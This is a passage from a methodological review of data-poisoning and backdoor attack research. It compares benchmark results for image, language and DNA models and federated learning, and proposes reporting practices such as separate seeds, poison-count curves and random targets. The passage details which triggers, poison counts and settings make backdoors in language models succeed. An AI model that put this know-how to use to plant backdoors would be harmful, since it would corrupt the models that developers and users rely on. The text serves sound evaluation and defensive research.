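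Wu and colleagues tested the four strategies with BadNets, Blended and two attacks with less visible triggers. They used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes), one ResNet-18 variant, and poisoning rates of 1% and 10%. In their January 2024 preprint, they conclude that random selection is the best strategy in most cases and that minimum margin also does well. Least confidence and maximum entropy beat random selection and minimum margin only for BadNets on GTSRB at 10%.

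In the July 2024 version, Wu and colleagues instead emphasize that random selection and minimum margin generally did better than the other two strategies at a 1% poisoning rate, while most strategies performed alike at 10%. They conclude that the choice of poisoned samples is an important factor, especially at low rates.

The two conclusions are compatible. Selection matters at 1% because two of the strategies did worse than random, but none clearly did better. The July version describes finding a strategy more effective and stable than random selection as an open problem. The similar results at 10% are expected from the shape of the ASR curve, since 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images are usually enough whichever ones the attacker picks.

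The results also fit those for CBS, which resembles minimum margin. CBS measures the gap between the true class and the attacker's target, while minimum margin measures the gap between the top two classes, whichever they are. Neither gives the attacker a clear advantage over random selection when the victim has no defense. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues argue that minimum margin should suit a backdoor better than the other two rankings because it finds images close to a second class. That helps only if the second class is the attacker's target, and even then the image may be weak poison under the geometric model.

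The three rankings in BackdoorBench depend only on how a clean model responds to the clean image, so an image gets the same rank whatever the trigger or target class. FUS instead counts forgetting events for the poisoned samples, so the trigger and the new label both affect the ranking. This may be why FUS improved on random selection while the clean-model rankings didn't. BackdoorBench's comparison doesn't include FUS, so no experiment here tests all of these methods under the same conditions.

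The July version also says that ASR often fluctuates widely across repeated runs of an attack, and it attributes this to the random choice of poisoned samples. It does not quantify the fluctuation.

### Redrawing ten poisoned examples

*PoisonForge* (2026) measures how much language models' ASR changes with the data. Sun, Suri and colleagues mixed ten poisoned examples into 1,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned openly available models on the mixture. The attack has no trigger phrase. The attacker chooses a task, such as writing a poem from a title, and tries to make the model mention a particular word or kind of word whenever someone gives it that task. ASR is the share of responses to the task that contain the target.

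Sun and colleagues ran most of their experiments with a single data seed, the number that determines which examples enter the training set. To check whether the choice of seed mattered, they repeated the main poem-writing experiment with three data seeds, testing 16 versions of the attack on each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. This isolates the effect of the data better than Lelle's study, in which one seed also set the adapter's initial weights and the order of the data. However, a new data seed may change the clean examples as well as the poisoned ones.

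They report a median standard error across seeds of 5.1 percentage points and a mean of 5.6. With three seeds, those correspond to standard deviations of 8.8 and 9.7. But they also say that only a small number of combinations have a standard deviation above 10, which would be surprising if the average were 9.7. The 5.1 may therefore be a standard deviation mislabeled as a standard error. Either way, changing the data typically moved ASR by between five and nine points.

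The main text gives a more reassuring figure, with all standard deviations below seven points. This is true only after averaging over four kinds of target word, which cancels some of the variation. The individual combinations include three with much larger spreads:

| Model | Target | Mean ASR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | A fixed name, mentioned five times per example | 63.7% | 16.2 |
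| Gemma-2-9B | A fixed year, mentioned five times per example | 61.3% | 13.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B | Any location in a chosen region | 57.0% | 16.0 |

All three means are close to the middle of the scale, where the spread should be largest, based on the earlier argument about steepness. With only three seeds, a 95% interval for the first row's mean is about ±40 points.

Sun and colleagues suggest that in these cases the wording of the few poisoned examples matters more than the design of the attack. They didn't test this directly, but another of their experiments supports it. They trained Qwen-2-7B on poisoned responses of about 1,000 words that each mentioned the target once. When the mention could appear anywhere, ASR was 13.2% when the target was a year and 15.4% when it was a location. When the mention had to appear in the first fifth of the response, ASR rose to 45.6% and 55.6%. The mix of early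 and late mentions would vary between ordinary draws of ten examples, so one draw could easily be stronger than another.

With every seed, poisoned examples that mentioned the target five times worked better than those that mentioned it once, and years were the easiest category to teach. These effects are much larger than the noise, since five mentions roughly doubled the attack success rate.

Smaller differences and results close to a threshold are less reliable. The paper's main finding is that 11 of 12 models exceed an ASR of 70% in their most vulnerable configuration. Three of the 11 had a maximum between 70% and 74%, so another data seed could have put some of them below 70%. Taking the highest ASR from 16 configurations also favors those whose single draw of poisoned examples happened to be effective.

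### Fixed pairs and random pairs of classes

Triggerless attacks involve two classes, the base class that supplies the poisoned images and the class of the target image. The original feature collision experiments mostly used frogs as the base and airplanes as the target, and the convex polytope experiments used only ships as the base and frogs as the target. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that neither set of experiments used randomly chosen pairs, and wrote that success rates "change dramatically" with random pairs.

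Their own figures show smaller changes. They ran 100 trials with random pairs and 100 with each paper's original pair:

| Attack | Random pairs | Original pair | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% ± 2.71 | 80% ± 4.00 | 12 points |
| Convex polytope | 88% ± 3.25 | 83% ± 3.76 | 5 points |

The numbers after the ± signs are standard errors. To test whether a gap could be chance, divide it by its own standard error:

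gap / √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

The ratio for feature collision is 12/4.83, or about 2.5. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so there is probably a real, moderate effect. The ratio for convex polytope is 5/4.97, or about 1.0. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the evidence shows no clear effect.

In both cases, the original pairs gave lower success rates than random ones, so these papers may have slightly understated their attacks' success in this respect. This is evidence against the common suspicion that authors choose pairs that make their attack look stronger.

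Attack success could still vary "dramatically" between individual pairs. Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs, so 100 random trials include each pair only about once. That is enough to estimate the average over pairs, but it shows almost nothing about how much they differ. An average of 92% could come from 90 pairs that all succeed about 92% of the time, or from many that always succeed and a few that usually fail. Distinguishing these cases would require many trials for each of several pairs, and the paper tested only one fixed pair per attack.

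The original papers ran too few trials to detect these effects. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the feature collision experiments used 30 trials each and the convex polytope experiments used 50, each time on the same pretrained models. The hidden-trigger paper did use random pairs, but ran only ten trials on CIFAR-10. At a true success rate of 80%, 30 trials give a standard error of about seven points. With ten trials, the standard error can reach 16 points, depending on the true rate. A 12-point difference between pairs would have been hard to detect in either case.

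Class effects appear to be stronger in clean-label backdoor attacks. Turner and colleagues' plain patches worked well for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A paper that tested a single class would therefore have reported a working attack, a weak one, or a failure, depending on the class.

Whether to report the average or the best class depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs stop signs to be classified as speed-limit signs cannot choose another pair, while one who only wants to cause some error can choose the easiest. To compare attacks, Schwarzschild and colleagues draw the classes and images at random from a fixed seed and give every attack the same draws, so no attack looks better just because it got easier pairs.

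### Targets in text

The attacker's choice of target also matters in language models, where it can have a larger effect than the data seed. Sun and colleagues tried four kinds of target (years, locations, animals and people's names) in two versions. In one version, the model had to learn to mention a fixed word, such as "1997" or "Guatemala", and in the other, any member of a category, such as any country in Central America.

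With five mentions per poisoned example, average ASR across 12 models for a fixed word ranged from 50.4% for names to 64.5% for years. For a whole category, it ranged from 12.7% for names to 77.9% for years. The category version would therefore look like the stronger attack in a study that tested only years, but would seem to barely work in one that tested only names.

The reason seems to be how easily the model can generalize from ten examples. The poisoned examples for years contained only seven different years, but the trained models produced 39 on average. For names, the models mostly repeated the two or three in the examples.

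The choice of target task mattered about as much. Mean ASR was 38.8% for writing a poem from a title, 22.0% for expanding a summary into a story, and 12.3% for writing a story around given facts. Sun and colleagues attribute the differences to how much freedom each task allows, since a story that must include certain facts leaves less room for an unrelated word.

They also found that ASR for fixed words tended to be higher when the word was common on the web, with a rank correlation of 0.30 and a p-value of 0.04. This is weak evidence because the experiment used only four words. "1997" and "birds" are far more common than "Guatemala" and "Michael Jackson", but they are also different kinds of words, and testing the same four on 12 models doesn't show whether frequency or kind explains the difference. Separating the two would require testing several words of each kind, some common and some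 rare.

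## Results when every attack faces the same training settings

Two benchmarks each hold the victim's settings, the target classes and the poison count fixed across many attacks. Most attacks almost always fail under the conditions that Schwarzschild and colleagues chose, whereas most succeed in BackdoorBench.

### A benchmark that allows only small changes

After retesting the four attacks described earlier, Schwarzschild and colleagues designed a standard test and added two newer triggerless attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. Bullseye Polytope is a variant of convex polytope that puts the target's features at the center of the poisons' features, not just somewhere among them. Witches' Brew is the gradient-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues.

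Every attack gets the same 100 random draws of target image and classes, and each draw requires a newly trained victim. The attacker may change each pixel value of a poison by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. Backdoor attacks may use any 5-by-5 patch at test time, but the pixel limit rules out a visible patch in the training images. The victim trains in one of two ways:

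- **From scratch.** The attacker perturbs 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, working from a ResNet-18. The victim trains a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 or a VGG11 for 200 epochs with SGD, flips and crops. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold after epochs 100 and 150.
- **Transfer learning.** The victim takes a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes, and trains only a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisons. In the white-box test, the attacker has the victim's exact pretrained ResNet-18. In the black-box test, the attacker still works from that ResNet-18, but the victim uses a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2.

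Both victims are reasonable when judged by clean accuracy. With only 2,500 images, a ResNet-18 reached 80% accuracy through transfer learning and 60% from scratch, so a victim with little data would choose transfer learning.

The table gives the share of the 100 trials that succeeded when the victim trained from scratch.

| Attack | Needs a trigger? | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
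| Witches' Brew | No | 45% | 25% | 8% | 26% |
| Bullseye Polytope | No | 3% | 3% | 1% | 2.3% |
| Feature collision | No | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | No | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Yes | 0% | 4% | 1% | 2.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | Yes | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1.0% |

(The three hidden-trigger figures average 1.7%, not 2.7%, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

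The last five attacks are hard to tell apart from no attack. An unpoisoned ResNet-18 in the same study mislabels about 5% of test images. If those mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, the network would give a random target the attacker's label about 0.6% of the time. Only Witches' Brew clearly works, and it does much better when the victim's network has the same architecture as the attacker's. Its 45% success rate is still about half of what Geiping and colleagues reported for victims that use data augmentation, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

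Both the victim's settings and the pixel limit contribute to these low figures. In the earlier retest, the pixel limit alone cut feature collision's success from 92% to 7%.

### Transfer learning and knowledge of the network

In transfer learning, success depends mainly on whether the attacker has the victim's pretrained network. Schwarzschild and colleagues published two sets of results, one in the main text and one in the appendix, and they disagree for four of the five attacks. (They didn't test Witches' Brew here because its inventors hadn't considered transfer learning.)

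| Attack | White-box, main text | White-box, appendix | Black-box, main text | Black-box, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 85% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 24% | 7% | 4.5% |
| Feature collision | 22% | 16% | 7% | 3.5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 2% | 9.5% | 4% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 3% | 6.5% | 3.5% |

All eight of the differing figures are lower in the appendix, which suggests that the differences come from a change between two runs of the benchmark rather than from chance. The discrepancy changes which attack leads the black-box test, but it doesn't affect the main finding, because every black-box figure is low. The two black-box victim models mislabel 20% and 25% of ordinary test images, so by the same reasoning as before, they would give a random target the attacker's label about 2.5% of the time with no poison.

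Bullseye Polytope's success rate falls from 85% to 8.5% when the attacker has no access to the network. A white-box attacker is plausible here because many victims build on a pretrained network that anyone can download. But the 85% applies only to those victims, and only if the attacker knows which network they chose.

Poisoning more images makes some attacks much more successful. When the attacker could poison 250 of the 2,500 images instead of 25, feature collision succeeded in 93% of white-box trials. It still succeeded in only 17% of black-box trials, but computing the poisons on several networks raised that to 69%. The two backdoor attacks did not exceed 10% success at any poisoning budget.

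Success rates also depend on the dataset. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of from-scratch trials and Witches' Brew in 32%. With 25 trials each, the standard errors are about ten points, so the two can't be ranked. Bullseye Polytope's increase from 2.3% on CIFAR-10 is too large to be noise, possibly because the attacker's 250 poisons make up half of a TinyImageNet class, while the 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 make up only a tenth.

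### BackdoorBench's fixed settings

*Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, lists the settings that the attacks share on CIFAR-10. The victim model trains for 100 epochs using SGD with momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 and a batch size of 128. The random seed is 0, and the target class is always 0 (airplane).

The benchmark researchers didn't tune each attack for each test, partly because they consider an attack's sensitivity to its own settings to be part of its performance. They used the values recommended in the original papers. Where a paper didn't recommend a value, they searched for one that reproduced the published clean accuracy and ASR in a matching experiment, then kept it for all other tests. For attacks that needed this search, the benchmark can't independently confirm the original result, so the informative tests are those at other poisoning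 rates and on other networks and datasets.

It is also unclear whether the victim models were trained with data augmentation. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they left it out, but their ResNet reached 93.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the ResNet-18 of Schwarzschild and colleagues came close to that only with augmentation. In the 2024 edition, Wu and colleagues write that BadNets is learned slowly because its small patch can't withstand "the sample augmentation during the training process". The victim models were therefore probably trained with augmentation, which makes the results a stronger test of the attacks.

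### Success at different poisoning rates

BadNets in this benchmark is almost exactly the white-square example, and Blended's faint overlay is a Hello Kitty picture. Wu and colleagues report these ASRs for a ResNet on CIFAR-10:

| Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 56.1% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 50.1% | 93.3% |
| 500 | 1% | 74.7% | 94.9% |
| 2,500 | 5% | 88.7% | 99.6% |
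| 5,000 | 10% | 95.0% | 99.9% |

Both attacks work well at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, but their success rates differ widely at lower ones. SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, behaves like BadNets, with an ASR of 1.6% at 50 poisoned images and 35.7% at 250.

The BadNets column also shows that attacks with the same name can have very different ASRs. In He and colleagues' sample-selection experiments, BadNets reached 99.9% on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, while BackdoorBench's version reached 50.1% with 250. The networks are similar, so the gap must come from details such as the patch, its position and the training recipe.

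At a poisoning rate of 10%, attacks usually reach a high ASR. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer, a newer type of image network. When fine-tuned on unpoisoned data, it reached 96.6% accuracy on clean images.

| Attack | Labels of the poisoned images | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | Correct | 99.8% | 86.9% |
| Blended | Wrong | 99.7% | 96.5% |
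| SSBA | Wrong | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Input-Aware | Wrong | 96.3% | 92.1% |
| BadNets | Wrong | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| SIG (faint stripes) | Correct | 92.6% | 87.0% |

The two clean-label attacks lose almost ten points of clean accuracy, probably because poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 means poisoning all 5,000 airplanes in the training set. The network would then fail on ordinary airplanes, as in Turner and colleagues' whole-class experiment. A victim who checked accuracy class by class would notice at once, so these two ASRs are poor evidence that clean-label backdoors work in practice.

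A high poisoning rate can also make an attack easier to remove. One defense, anti-backdoor learning, sets aside the 500 training images the network fits fastest and then trains the network to forget them. Wu and colleagues found that for the label-consistent attack, none of those 500 images were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all of them were at 10%. Under several defenses, ASR rises and then drops sharply as the poisoning rate increases.

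Some attack failures in BackdoorBench are due more to the victim network than to the attack. At a 5% poisoning rate, BadNets, SSBA, WaNet and the label-consistent attack couldn't plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3. That network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 64.7%, so few people would have used it. The 2024 edition replaced it with networks whose clean accuracy exceeds 92%.

Most of these figures come from seed 0. Wu and colleagues reran the poisoning-rate experiments on one ResNet with five seeds and found the same trends, with small standard deviations except under certain defenses. These small deviations seem at odds with their 2024 remark that ASR often fluctuates widely when researchers repeat an attack. A small spread is expected where ASR is close to 100%, but at 250 images BadNets is in the middle of its transition range.

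### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The victim models are too similar to explain the disagreement. Both are ResNets with about 94% or 95% clean accuracy, trained using SGD with the same momentum and batch size and a falling learning rate. The setups differ mostly in the attacker.

Schwarzschild and colleagues allow each pixel value to change by at most 8, which excludes the attacks that do best in BackdoorBench. BadNets' white square can change a pixel value by up to 255, and Blended's 20% overlay can change one by up to 51. Both attacks also have the advantage of mislabeling their poisoned images.

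Schwarzschild and colleagues chose that limit because the attacks they tested are supposed to produce natural-looking images, and some of the original poisoned images were unrecognizable. They concede that in many settings, escaping automated filters may matter more than looking natural. The limit is fair if someone inspects the training data, but it understates the threat when images are scraped from the web and nobody inspects them.

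Both benchmarks test Turner and colleagues' attack, which BackdoorBench calls label-consistent and Schwarzschild and colleagues call the clean-label backdoor. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, it succeeded in 1% of from-scratch trials, using 500 poisons and an almost invisible trigger. In BackdoorBench, it had an ASR of 99.8%, using 5,000 poisons and a visible trigger. The networks also differ, but the gap in attack budget is enough to explain most of the difference in results.

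The same poisoning rate can mean very different numbers of poisoned images, which makes results hard to compare. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% and scaled the dataset from 500 images to 50,000, using each attack's original setup. Convex polytope's success fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. Nearly all of that rise came after the number of poisoned images passed 200. In BackdoorBench, BadNets at a 0.1% poisoning rate had an attack success rate of 1.2% on CIFAR-10, where 0.1% is 50 images, and 75.9% on ImageNet, where it is about 1,300.

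Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source, to estimate how much poison an attacker could realistically place. The largest source for each class supplied between 5 and 14 images. An attacker who controls one website might therefore poison around a tenth of a class, the amount their CIFAR-10 benchmark allows, but not an entire class.

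The success rates also measure different things, since Witches' Brew's 26% is a share of trials and BadNets' 95% is a share of test images. The triggerless attacker has the harder task but doesn't need access to the input at test time, so the attack can still be a serious threat at a lower success rate.

### Which attacks depend on favorable settings

Dirty-label backdoors such as BadNets and Blended work against accurate networks under ordinary training, so their success isn't due to the victim's settings. Blended works with only 250 poisoned images. Their published figures look good mainly because of high poisoning rates. The control test doesn't count the poisoning rate as an attacker-favorable setting because it is part of the attacker's budget, but ASR at 10% poisoning is a poor guide to ASR at 0.5%.

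The original experiments on feature collision and convex polytope trained victims without data augmentation and allowed attackers larger pixel changes. Without those advantages, both attacks do no better than chance against a victim who trains from scratch. They remain a threat to a victim who reuses a public network, especially if the attacker can supply a tenth of the data. Bullseye Polytope is much stronger in that situation, but it also does poorly against a victim who trains from scratch.

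Witches' Brew keeps a substantial part of its success because Geiping and colleagues built augmentation into the attack. It still depends on the victim's architecture, with its success rate falling from 45% on ResNet-18 to 8% on VGG11.

The evidence on the two clean-label backdoor attacks in Schwarzschild and colleagues' study is less clear. The hidden-trigger backdoor never exceeded 10% success in any benchmark test, so its published success appears to come from its original setup. For Turner and colleagues' attack, one benchmark used a trigger too faint for a fair test and the other used too much poison. Turner and colleagues' own results with the four-corner trigger, which needed about 300 poisoned images against victims who augment their training data, lie between the two benchmarks and are probably the better guide.

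Results under shared training settings are inconclusive for attacks that control training, such as Input-Aware and WaNet, because fixing the learning rate would test a weaker attacker than the one their papers describe.

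## Reporting practices that would expose fragile results

A shared benchmark tests attacks after publication, but researchers who propose an attack could show most of its dependence on settings and seeds in the original paper by changing what they report. The table lists eight reporting practices, with the failure each would reveal and the extra training it requires.

| Practice | Failure it would reveal | Extra training |
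|---|---|---|
| List every victim setting and who controls it | A setting that helps the attack and that the stated attacker couldn't choose | None |
| Tune the victim for clean accuracy before running the attack | An attack that works only on a badly trained model | A search on clean data, or none with a published recipe |
| Report ASR under at least one standard alternative | An attack that depends on one optimizer, network or schedule | A few runs per alternative |
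| Plot ASR against poison count | A poison count so high that any attack would succeed | At least one run per count |
| Give the poison count as well as the percentage | Equal percentages that hide very different amounts of poison | None |
| Draw targets at random | A class, image or word that happens to be easy to attack | None, if each run gets a new target |
| Vary the seeds for weights, data order and poisoned samples separately | A lucky draw, and where the luck came from | Several runs per source |
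| Show every run | An average that no single run resembles | None |

### A column for who controls each setting

Many papers already list their training settings, usually in an appendix. Adding a column for who would control each setting under the stated threat model would let readers check whether the attacker could have chosen the settings used.

Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, give enough detail to fill in such a column. They planted backdoors in language models of DNA, which learn to continue a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Their attacker slips corrupted sequences into the public databases that supply the training data. In each corrupted sequence a short trigger is followed by a fixed payload, such as 1,000 letters of A, and the backdoor works if the trained model writes out the payload after the trigger. For their small version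 of Evo 2, a DNA model, the table would look like this:

| Setting | Value | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer and schedule | Adam, with a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak | Model developer |
| Training length | 10,000 steps of 288 sequences | Model developer |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | Model developer |
| Trigger and payload | For example, a 19-letter trigger and 1,000 letters of A | Attacker |
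| Amount of poison | About 1% of the sequences or less | Attacker, within what the databases accept |
| When the model sees the poison | Rarely at first, then more and more often | Model developer |
| Seed for initial weights and data order | 1234 | Model developer |

The timing of the poison fails the control test, because someone who uploads sequences to a database can't decide when training will reach them. Koilakos and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that packing the poison toward the end comparatively favors the attack, since little clean training follows to dilute it, and that the attack might need higher doses under another schedule. The falling learning rate could have the opposite effect by weakening the late poison, as it did in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Koilakos and colleagues report no run with evenly spread poison, so the net effect is unknown.

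Papers on federated learning need a table of training settings with separate columns for honest and malicious clients, as in Lachnit and Karame's survey of 15 attack papers. For one of the 15, they could recover little from the code beyond the two learning rates. Authors should generate the table from the code that produced the results, because a paper and its code can disagree.

The table should also include the server's averaging rule. DarkFed's code divides the sum of the clients' updates by the total number of clients instead of the number that took part in the round, a mistake inherited from an early version of the standard algorithm's paper. This made no difference in DarkFed's experiments, where all 20 clients took part in every round. With 10 clients selected out of 100, it would shrink every combined update to a tenth of its correct size. Lachnit and Karame corrected the rule before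 running their tests.

When the attacker does the training, as in Lelle's experiments, one line covers every training setting.

### Fixing the victim before the attack

To test an attack on a reasonable victim, authors can tune the training settings on clean data, select them by clean accuracy, and freeze them before running the attack. The order matters because authors who adjust the victim after seeing the ASR will tend to keep the changes that raise it, even without meaning to. The settings from this one search can be used for every attack in the paper, including the older baselines.

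Several training configurations often have nearly the same clean accuracy. An accuracy of 95% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so configurations within half a point of each other are practically tied, but their ASR can still differ widely. Authors could attack two or three of the tied configurations and report the highest and lowest ASR.

Lachnit and Karame ask researchers to test new federated attacks against their recommended honest-client settings. They chose those settings partly for resistance, so the settings make a good second test, but a victim tuned for accuracy is the better choice for the main result. They also ask researchers to test defenses against attackers who re-tune, which guards against the opposite error of understating an attack.

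A standard alternative can be any setting that many victims would use, such as SGD instead of Adam or a ResNet-18 instead of an AlexNet. Authors should name it before seeing the results and report it whatever the outcome. Benchmarks for backdoor detectors need alternatives too, because detectors that do well on models poisoned at default settings can miss backdoors planted with lighter or heavier training. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) reports this result.

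A comparison between attacks also has to give them the same limits on pixel changes and the same patch size. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the original convex polytope experiments put a hard limit on how far that attack could change each pixel, but compared it with a version of feature collision that had only a penalty on large changes. They also found that the success of backdoor attacks rises strongly with patch size, and concluded that researchers must compare these attacks using identical patches. The patches in the original hidden-trigger and clean-label attacks differed sevenfold in area.

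### Poison as a curve and as a count

Attack success at a single high poison count is weak evidence of how an attack compares with others. A curve of success against poison count is more informative and doesn't have to take much compute. On CIFAR-10, seven runs at 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 poisoned images cover 0.05% to 3.2% of the training set. They locate the transition range to within about a factor of two, and any remaining runs can go there. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's resistance point summarizes the curve in one number.

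Koilakos and colleagues found a way to use less compute when plotting attack success against the share of poisoned data. They saved copies of the model during one training run as that share rose, and measured how often the trigger worked in each copy. For one trigger on Evo 2, success rose from 2% when poison made up 0.35% of the sequences seen so far to 100% when it made up 0.69%.

This method mixes up the amount of poison with the amount of training. In the Evo 2 schedule, the number of poisoned sequences after a fraction f of training is

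poisoned sequences = N × f²

where N is the total by the end. The number of sequences of all kinds is proportional to f, so the poisoned share is also proportional to f. Suppose the share reaches 1% at the end of the 2.88 million sequences, which makes N 28,800. Halfway through, the share is 0.5%, and the model has seen 7,200 poisoned sequences among 1.44 million. Doubling the percentage has therefore quadrupled the poison count and doubled the length of training. A model trained to the end with 0.5% poison would have seen 14,400 poisoned sequences, twice as many as the halfway copy, and might behave quite differently. The curve is a useful record of one run, but it can't replace separate runs at each dose.

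Percentages are also ambiguous without a stated denominator. In the same paper's experiment on fine-tuning a larger Evo 2 model, 10% poison made the trigger work 76% of the time. That means 10% of the training sequences that overlap one kind of protein-binding site, which is 1,720 sequences, or 3.4% of the 50,000 in the training set. Koilakos and colleagues give all three figures, which is a good practice to copy.

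Percentages are even less informative in federated learning, where an attacker can control a fixed share of the clients or insert one malicious client every few rounds. Reporting the number of malicious updates would put these attacks on the same scale. The settings in Lachnit and Karame's survey imply about 50 malicious updates for A3FL (5% of ten clients per round, for 100 rounds), 14 for FCBA and 250 for Neurotoxin. A reader couldn't work out these differences from "5% of clients" alone. The count doesn't fully measure an attack's strength, though, because FCBA's clients scale up their updates so that each one can replace the shared model.

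### Random targets and separate seeds

According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, some poisoning papers tested their attack on a single target image or started every experiment from one pretrained model. Researchers who already plan repeated runs can draw a new target for each one without adding compute. For CIFAR-10 backdoors, ten runs can cover all ten target classes, and labeling each result with its class lets readers spot an attack that works on only a few classes.

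Repeated trials provide separate evidence only about the factors that change between them. In their retests, Schwarzschild and colleagues drew one of ten pretrained models for each of 100 trials. If success depended only on the target image, these would be 100 independent tests, with a standard error of at most 5 points. If it depended only on the pretrained model, there would effectively be ten tests, and the standard error could be as high as 16 points. The first case is probably much closer to the truth, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm this. Their benchmark avoids the problem for victim models trained from scratch, because each trial starts with new random weights.

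A data-only attacker chooses which samples to poison, but the initial weights and data order are set at random on the victim's machine. If most of the spread in ASR comes from the choice of poisoned samples, an attacker who can train a stand-in model may be able to find a good set in advance. If most of it comes from the weights or data order, the attacker can't control it. With a single shared seed, as in Lelle's experiments, it is impossible to tell which case applies.

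Authors can separate the effects of weight initialization, data order and poison selection by giving each its own seed. Starting from one baseline run, they can change only the weight seed in four more runs, only the data-order seed in another four, and only the poison seed in another four. These 13 runs give five results for each source of randomness, counting the baseline. They miss any interaction between the sources, such as a set of poisoned samples that works well only in a certain order. Testing every combination of three values of each seed would detect interactions but takes 27 runs.

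An author who picks the strongest of several poison draws should test it again on new victims before reporting its ASR. The highest of several noisy results is likely to be partly luck, which won't carry over to new victims.

### How much a few runs can show

Suppose that an author decides in advance what counts as a success, such as an ASR above 90%, and that each new training run succeeds with probability p. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

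pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

When a defense paper reports only failed attacks, the same formula gives an upper bound on the chance that the next attack works.

| Runs | Lower bound on the chance of success, if all succeed | Upper bound on the chance of success, if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |

One successful run rules out only attacks that work less than 5% of the time. Three successes in three runs are still compatible with an attack that usually fails. Ten successes in ten runs support the claim that the attack usually works, with a lower bound of 74% on its success rate, and one failure among the ten reduces that bound to 61%. These bounds are the lowest success rates consistent with the results, not the most likely ones, so an author with other evidence, such as a smooth curve that is already flat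 at the reported poison count, can reasonably claim more.

The standard error of a triggerless attack's success rate is largest when the true rate is 50%. At that rate, it is 9.1 points with 30 trials, the number in the original feature collision experiments, and 5 points with 100. Comparisons between attacks are less precise because both success rates are uncertain. A gap has to reach about 25 points to be clearly more than chance with 30 trials per attack, and about 14 points with 100.

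The usual formula for the standard error is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. If none of 100 trials succeed, it gives an error of zero. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead use the worst case of 5 points whenever fewer than five trials succeed or fewer than five fail. This is cautious, but better than reporting the rate as if it were exact.

### Showing every run

With three runs, listing the three ASRs takes about as much space as a mean and a standard deviation, and it lets readers see whether a middling average came from three middling runs or from two successes and a failure. With more runs, a plot with one dot per model does the same.

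Papers should report clean accuracy beside each ASR. If training damages a model so badly that it classifies every image as an airplane, its ASR for the target class "airplane" is perfect, but its clean accuracy is 10%. If it classifies every image as a frog instead, its ASR is zero. Some FCBA runs in Lachnit and Karame's tests collapsed in this way.

Authors should also say how they score unclear outputs. Lelle's filter is supposed to answer with one of two labels. When the trigger is present, an answer with neither label counts as a successful attack, because the filter hasn't flagged the dangerous prompt. This makes sense for a security filter, but it also counts poisoning that merely breaks the model as a success, so authors should report unclear answers separately.

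Failed configurations are part of the record too. One of the three triggers that Koilakos and colleagues tested never worked on GENERator, their other DNA model, and they traced the failure instead of leaving the trigger out. GENERator reads DNA six letters at a time, and the last six letters of this trigger, ATATAT, were the third most common group in the training data. The model saw them about 31 million times in ordinary sequences and about 27,000 times in front of the payload. They compare triggers by the ratio

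ρ = poisoned examples / ordinary occurrences of the trigger's last group

The ratio was 0.0009 for the failed trigger and about 0.004 for each of the two that worked. One run per trigger isn't enough to locate the threshold. Still, reporting the failure is more useful to a defender than reporting only the two successes, because the comparison suggests that common sequences make poor triggers.

### Repeatable results and robust results

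A result is repeatable if someone else can run the same code with the same seeds and get the same number. It is robust if the number stays about the same with new seeds or with other reasonable settings. Fixing and publishing the seeds makes a result repeatable but doesn't show whether it is robust, because every rerun makes the same random choices.

Lachnit and Karame fixed all their seeds, made their software deterministic where possible, and published their code and logs. They don't report repeating their main experiments with other seeds. They used five seeds in one side check, which tested a change they had made to how FCBA assigns trigger pieces to its malicious clients. ASR rose slightly with four of the five seeds. If the change had no effect, ASR would rise with at least four of the five seeds about 19% of the time, so the check supports their conclusion that the change makes little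 difference. It doesn't measure how much their main sweeps would vary across seeds.

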